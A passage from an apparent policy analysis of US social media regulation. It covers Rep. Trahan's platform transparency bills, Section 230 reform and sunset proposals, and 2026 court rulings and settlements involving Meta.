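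The free speech problem is harder. An agency that studies platforms' effects on "civic discourse" could pressure them to suppress lawful opinions. Trahan's bill limited this danger by making the FTC's safety guidance voluntary and focusing it on design and moderation processes that "aim to be content neutral". But its reporting requirements were mandatory, and compelled reporting can also violate the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated it by making platforms report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. DSOSA's public reports on moderation might have raised a similar First Amendment problem.

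The two parties disagreed more about what the FTC should do than about whether it needed staff. McMorris Rodgers distrusted the agency's direction under its chair, Lina Khan, and opposed giving it more money and power without a privacy law. But her fellow Republican Bilirakis said their party's own privacy proposal included a new FTC bureau, and he wanted it to have enough staff.

On Section 230, DSOSA provided only that the section could not block enforcement of the new law or the FTC's existing power to demand information. It did not change platforms' immunity from lawsuits over users' posts.

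### What outsiders would learn about a ranking algorithm

If DSOSA had applied to Facebook's 2018 formula, the company would have had to name the most important inputs in its terms of service and offer a feed that did not use personal information to order posts. If the FTC required it, certified researchers would also have learned what the software was designed to maximize and how much each input mattered, so they might have found out without a leak how much more a comment counted than a like. They could also have used the stream of popular posts to check whether angry posts were reaching more people.

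They still could not have said with confidence what a different formula would do, because the bill did not let outsiders order tests like Facebook's own. It listed information about how platforms "conduct internal studies", including the metrics they used, but did not clearly cover the results. It also did not list a platform's source code or trained model, though the FTC could have added to the list.

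Stepanov's memo about Zuckerberg's reluctance to sacrifice engagement would probably have stayed secret as well, because a description of an algorithm can show what it rewards but not which fixes executives turned down.

### What became of the bills and of researchers' access

None of the three bills became law. The Social Media DATA Act had 24 sponsors, all Democrats, and did not advance beyond Trahan's own subcommittee, according to LegiScan's *Social Media DATA Act* (2021). DSOSA had five sponsors, also all Democrats, and stopped at the same point, according to LegiScan's *Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act of 2022* (2022). Democrats controlled the House at the time, so Republican opposition cannot fully explain why the bills failed.

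In July 2022 the committee tried the route Republicans preferred, approving a bipartisan privacy bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it, and all these bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023.

The Safe Social Media Act, a House bill from November 2025, is much more modest. It would have the FTC and the health secretary conduct one study of teenagers' social media use, including how algorithms use their personal information, and recommend policies (Digital Policy Alert's *Safe Social Media Act (HB 6290) was introduced to House of Representatives*). It would not give independent researchers continuing access to platform data.

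Meta remained largely free to decide what data Americans outside the company could see. In August 2024 it closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers had used to track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, added view counts, which CrowdTangle did not show. But Meta restricted it to researchers at academic and nonprofit institutions, which shut out most newsrooms. DSOSA would have required the largest platforms to provide a comparable tool, but it let the FTC decide whether the public would get a version, so newsrooms might still have lacked access.

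In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn, who had researched virtual reality at Meta, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the company had responded to Haugen's disclosures by tightening control over its researchers. He testified that its lawyers screened and edited research on harm to users, including children. Meta denied suppressing research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in its virtual reality division since 2022. Those approvals do not refute his testimony, since lawyers could still have changed what the studies reported. However, his account comes from one former employee and concerns virtual reality, not Instagram.

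If he is right, he also exposed a weakness in DSOSA. Its auditors would check whether a company had disclosed the risks "known to the provider", and a company whose lawyers had kept a finding out of its research could more easily say it did not know. The auditors would also judge whether the company's methods of looking for risks were adequate, and that check would matter more for such a company.

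## Section 230 reform and Trahan's position, December 2021 to 2026

Trahan's bills left platforms' protection from lawsuits over users' posts intact, but other Democrats on her committee wanted to narrow it. On 1 December 2021 the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology heard testimony, including Haugen's, on four bills that would do so. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, who chaired the full committee, said in his *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2021) that this was the first of two hearings on holding social media companies accountable. The second was the consumer protection hearing on 9 December.

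It is unclear whether Trahan attended the 1 December hearing. Her subcommittee did not hold it, and the committee's memo lists the witnesses but not the members present. She did quote Haugen's testimony a week later.

### The four bills and Haugen's remedy

Mike Doyle of Pennsylvania, the subcommittee's chair, began his opening statement with the death of Wesley Greer, the young man in the *Dyroff* case. Police had investigated the dealer several times over his activity on the site that connected him with Greer, according to Doyle's *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2021).

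One of the two bills about algorithms, the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, would remove a platform's Section 230 protection when its algorithm had amplified or recommended content directly relevant to a lawsuit over international terrorism or certain civil rights violations. A platform could keep its protection if the way it ordered posts was obvious and understandable to a reasonable user.

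The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act applied to content on any subject, but only where a recommendation had materially contributed to physical or severe emotional injury. It kept Section 230 immunity for searches that users typed themselves, for web hosting and similar infrastructure, and for platforms with fewer than five million monthly users.

House Energy and Commerce Committee staff described the *Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act of 2021* as covering platforms that "knowingly or recklessly" recommend harmful content. The bill's stated purpose (U.S. Congress, 2021) sets a looser test, requiring only that a platform "knew or should have known such provider was making a personalized recommendation". Meta knows that Instagram personalizes its recommendations, so this test would give it very little protection. The main limit on its liability would be the requirement of a serious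 injury.

The Civil Rights Modernization Act would remove protection for targeting ads in ways that violate civil rights laws. The SAFE TECH Act, the broadest of the four, would end protection for all paid advertising and protection against claims under several kinds of law, including antitrust, harassment and wrongful death. In some cases it would also stop platforms from using Section 230 to resist a court order to act.

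None of the four would by itself make a platform liable. A plaintiff would still have to show that the platform had broken some other law.

Haugen had told senators in October that Congress should hold Facebook responsible for its ranking decisions, not for individual posts, because it has complete control over its algorithms but much less over its users. Her *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021), for a House hearing on four bills, did not repeat this or choose among the bills. She warned members against "a long, drawn out debate over the minutiae of different legislative approaches" and put transparency first. When tobacco companies claimed that filtered cigarettes were safer, she wrote, independent scientists could test and refute the claim, but nobody could do the same with Facebook's claims.

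### Trahan's record on Section 230

There is no good evidence that Trahan has backed any particular change to platforms' immunity from lawsuits. The 38 sponsors listed in LegiScan's *Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act* (2021) include Sean Casten, her partner on DSOSA, and Seth Moulton, a fellow Massachusetts Democrat, but not Trahan. The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act had only four sponsors: Pallone, Doyle, Schakowsky and Anna Eshoo of California. The full House never voted on any of the four bills, so her voting record doesn't show her position on them.

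She did not lead the other two bills either, or any of the 2025 bills that Vinals Musquera, Hickey and colleagues list in *Section 230 Legislation Tracker*. The tracker names only lead sponsors, so she may have cosponsored one. Her absence from a bill does not prove that she opposed it, and her party's support for reform does not establish her own view.

Trahan has cosponsored the Algorithmic Accountability Act, according to LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). The bill would make companies assess the effects of automated systems they use for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. The similarly named Algorithm Accountability Act, by Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly, is a separate bill that would amend Section 230.

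Her most relevant statement came in 2022, when she introduced DSOSA and said it would help "to inform comprehensive and long overdue updates to the laws that govern the internet", according to Tech Policy Press' *Reps Trahan Schiff Casten Introduce Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act*. The idea is that Congress should learn how platforms work before it rewrites the rules for them. If researchers found, for example, that personalized recommendations harmed teenagers and ordinary search did not, Congress would have a reason to treat the two differently, as the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act did.

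That is a sensible order of work, but it can also become a reason to put off a decision for years. Trahan also did not take a position on Section 230 in that remark. She did not name the law, and "the laws that govern the internet" could just as well mean privacy law.

In December 2025, when a subcommittee was considering 18 bills on children's online safety, Trahan said, "I don't see a focus on platform design" (*Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, 2025). She also found no comprehensive privacy law or market reform among the bills. She objected most to the new House version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which she said combined weak standards with a "wide, low federal ceiling", meaning that federal law would stop states from going further.

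Trahan instead proposed breaking up monopolies and making it easier for users to take their data elsewhere, passing national privacy and online safety standards, and giving regulators independence and enough money. She did not mention Section 230 in the speech, though it also overrides inconsistent state laws and she could easily have connected it to her complaint about the federal ceiling. She called for regulators to focus on design in what they require of companies, but did not say whether families should be able to sue over design.

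### One recommended post under three rules

Suppose Instagram's software detects that a 15-year-old girl lingers on dieting videos, and it recommends a post in which a stranger urges readers to stop eating. She follows the advice and is hospitalized. Her parents sue Meta in federal court in California.

Under current law they would probably lose any claim about the recommendation. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026) on 3 November. It followed *Dyroff* and held that Section 230 barred a claim that Instagram's algorithms had connected sex traffickers with vulnerable people. It also rejected claims that Meta should have verified users' ages and identities or warned them about trafficking.

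The one claim that survived was that Meta had not provided an adequate way to report trafficking. The court reasoned that Meta could improve its reporting tool without necessarily having to monitor users' posts. The girl's parents might therefore have a chance if she had tried to report the post and the tool had failed. They would still have to prove that a working tool would have prevented the harm. The decision does not set a precedent, but it applies earlier rulings that do.

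The answer could change if the parents sued in Pennsylvania. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, which covers the state, held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died. The Supreme Court had recently held in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform compiling a feed can be exercising its own right to free speech. The Third Circuit concluded that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, for which it could be held liable. The Ninth Circuit has declined to read *Moody* as overruling *Dyroff*.

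Under the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, the parents could probably get past Section 230 anywhere in the country, because Instagram is large enough to be covered, the recommendation was personalized and the injury was serious. Whether the recommendation "materially contributed" to the injury is a question of fact, so a judge usually could not decide it before Meta handed over documents. If the girl had found the same post by searching for it, Section 230 would still protect Meta.

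They could still lose the case. They would need to persuade a court that Meta owed their daughter a duty of care and that the post, which may well be lawful speech, caused her illness. Internal surveys like those Haugen disclosed could help show that Meta knew of a risk, but they could not show what caused one girl's illness.

After a full sunset of Section 230, the parents could also sue Meta for hosting the post, no matter how the girl had found it. Courts would have to develop new rules from older law, which in defamation cases generally held distributors such as bookshops liable only if they knew about the illegal material. Under a similar rule for platforms, any user complaint could be a warning of a lawsuit, and deleting the post would be the cheapest response. Meta would also lose its statutory protection against people who sued over the removal of their posts, though it could still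 rely on the First Amendment and its terms of service.

### The arguments over changing the law

Supporters of reform argue that a company should answer for its own choices, including the choice to recommend a post. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Section 230 Of The Federal Communications Decency Act Of 1996* (2026) says the law is credited with making the modern internet possible but has also shielded platforms in cases that "shock the conscience". Some federal judges have also asked Congress to act. In a case about terrorist videos on YouTube, Ronald Gould of the Ninth Circuit wrote that courts might have to correct their own broad readings of Section 230 if Congress continued "to sleep at the switch".

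Public Knowledge's *Assessing Section 230 Reform Proposals in the 119th Congress* replies that a ranking algorithm makes editorial choices, which the First Amendment protects with or without Section 230. On this view, a bill aimed at algorithms would lead to expensive lawsuits that platforms would mostly win. Meanwhile, platforms would remove controversial but lawful posts to be safe, particularly posts by marginalized groups, whose speech they already remove too often.

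The constitutional point is less settled than that, because the Supreme Court said in *Moody* that it was not deciding about feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave. Facebook's 2018 formula came fairly close to that description. A platform could also respond to a bill about recommendations by leaving a risky post up but no longer recommending it. That would still hurt people who depend on recommendations to reach an audience, but less than removal would.

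Congress's one earlier attempt to narrow Section 230 is a better argument for caution. A 2018 law, usually called SESTA/FOSTA, exposed websites to lawsuits and prosecution for promoting or facilitating prostitution and sex trafficking. By March 2021 the Justice Department had brought one case under the law's main new criminal provision, according to a government audit that the committee's staff cited. The auditors found one civil suit under the same section, which a court had dismissed, though they had not searched exhaustively for suits under the rest of the law. Critics said that websites closed or changed their rules anyway, and that sex workers lost places where they could screen clients. Platforms seem to have changed their behavior mainly because they feared lawsuits, and a rule about "severe emotional injury" could make them fear lawsuits over a much wider range of posts.

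Opponents of reform also worry about the cost of defending weak cases. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology site Techdirt, wrote in an August 2026 post collected in Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230* that the law's true benefit is getting bogus cases thrown out early. A small forum might not survive a lawsuit it would eventually win. Much of this objection doesn't apply to the Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, which exempts platforms with fewer than five million monthly users. Early dismissal also ends good cases before plaintiffs can obtain evidence through discovery.

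Public Knowledge prefers rules that let researchers study recommendation systems, along with consumer protection rules against addictive design. Trahan has proposed similar rules, but she has not offered them as a reason to leave Section 230 unchanged.

### Proposals to end Section 230

By 2024 some senior members of Congress had given up on narrower bills. McMorris Rodgers, by then the committee's chair, and Pallone, by then its senior Democrat, drafted a bill that would end Section 230 in 2025. At a hearing on 22 May 2024, McMorris Rodgers said that members had introduced nearly 25 bills to amend the law in the past two Congresses and that lobbying by large technology companies had killed each of them. She wanted to "put a clock on making reforms", according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript House Hearing on Proposal to Sunset Section 230*. Pallone said a sunset would give Congress time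 to discuss which parts were worth keeping, but he also hoped the debate was "boiling to the point" where Congress could repeal the law, according to Communications Daily's *House Commerce Hears Section 230 Proposal as Senate Judiciary Eyes Parallel Effort* (2024).

The draft did not become law. In March 2025 Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, proposed repealing Section 230 through an amendment to a fentanyl bill, which passed without the amendment. He and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, also introduced a repeal bill in the same Congress. Public Knowledge's *119th Congress How Do the Section 230 Reform Proposals Rate* describes such bills as attempts to create urgency for other online safety legislation.

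The deadline would give platforms a strong reason to negotiate, but anyone who wanted Section 230 gone could wait for it to expire. The 25 failed bills help explain why McMorris Rodgers wanted a deadline, but they are also a reason to doubt that Congress would agree on a replacement in time. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opposed both a sunset and full repeal at a 2026 hearing covered in IAPP's *Section 230 at 30*, saying that platforms would censor more to protect themselves from lawsuits.

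### Design claims and the 2026 rulings

While Congress debated Section 230, plaintiffs looked for claims it did not cover. Many now bring design claims, which blame an injury on the platform's own features rather than on what users posted. An important early success was *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), brought by parents of teenagers who died in a car crash. One of the teenagers had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let the case proceed because the parents alleged that the filter encouraged fast driving, and that claim did not depend on what anyone posted.

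Endless scroll and automatic recommendations are harder to separate from posts. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

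This is partly true, since nobody would scroll for hours through an empty feed. But people might find it much easier to stop scrolling through the same posts if the feed ended or the app stopped sending alerts, and a company can change those features without judging any posts. The argument is much weaker for recommendations, because recommending posts means choosing content.

The Ninth Circuit had a chance to clarify this in appeals arising from thousands of lawsuits against Meta and other companies. The trial judge had ruled that Section 230 blocked claims about some features and not others. Meta appealed immediately, arguing that the law gave it a right not to face trial. On 10 August 2026, in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the court held that Section 230 is a defense to liability and not an immunity from being sued. A company that loses on this defense must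 therefore usually wait until the case ends to appeal. The court dismissed the appeals without deciding which features Section 230 protects.

Meta had pointed to the law's words "no cause of action may be brought". The judges read them as part of a clause that overrides inconsistent state laws, and found no sign in the law's history that Congress had meant to rule out trials.

Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objected on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that the ruling would make it harder for services large and small to get lawsuits dismissed early. A platform may now have to go through discovery and a trial before anyone can correct a trial judge's mistake, and the ruling gives plaintiffs more leverage to demand a settlement. But trial judges can still dismiss a case at the start, as they did in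 *Dyroff*, and the ruling does not change the test they apply.

Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion and change Facebook and Instagram to settle the states' case, which went to trial that month, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. The judge approved the deal with 29 states. The settlement left no final answer on how much of the states' case Section 230 would have blocked.

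In June 2026, Mion reported in *Meta lobbies Congress for immunity from lawsuits alleging online harm to children* that Meta was also asking lawmakers to include such immunity in KOSA. The version senators introduced in May 2025 stated that it would neither expand nor limit Section 230, so Meta was asking for something new. Its request suggests that it did not trust Section 230 to stop the design claims.

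Public responses from Trahan to the sunset proposals, the verdict, the August ruling or the lobbying are hard to find. She opposed the House version of KOSA six months before the lobbying report, but her objections were to its weak standards and its limits on the states.
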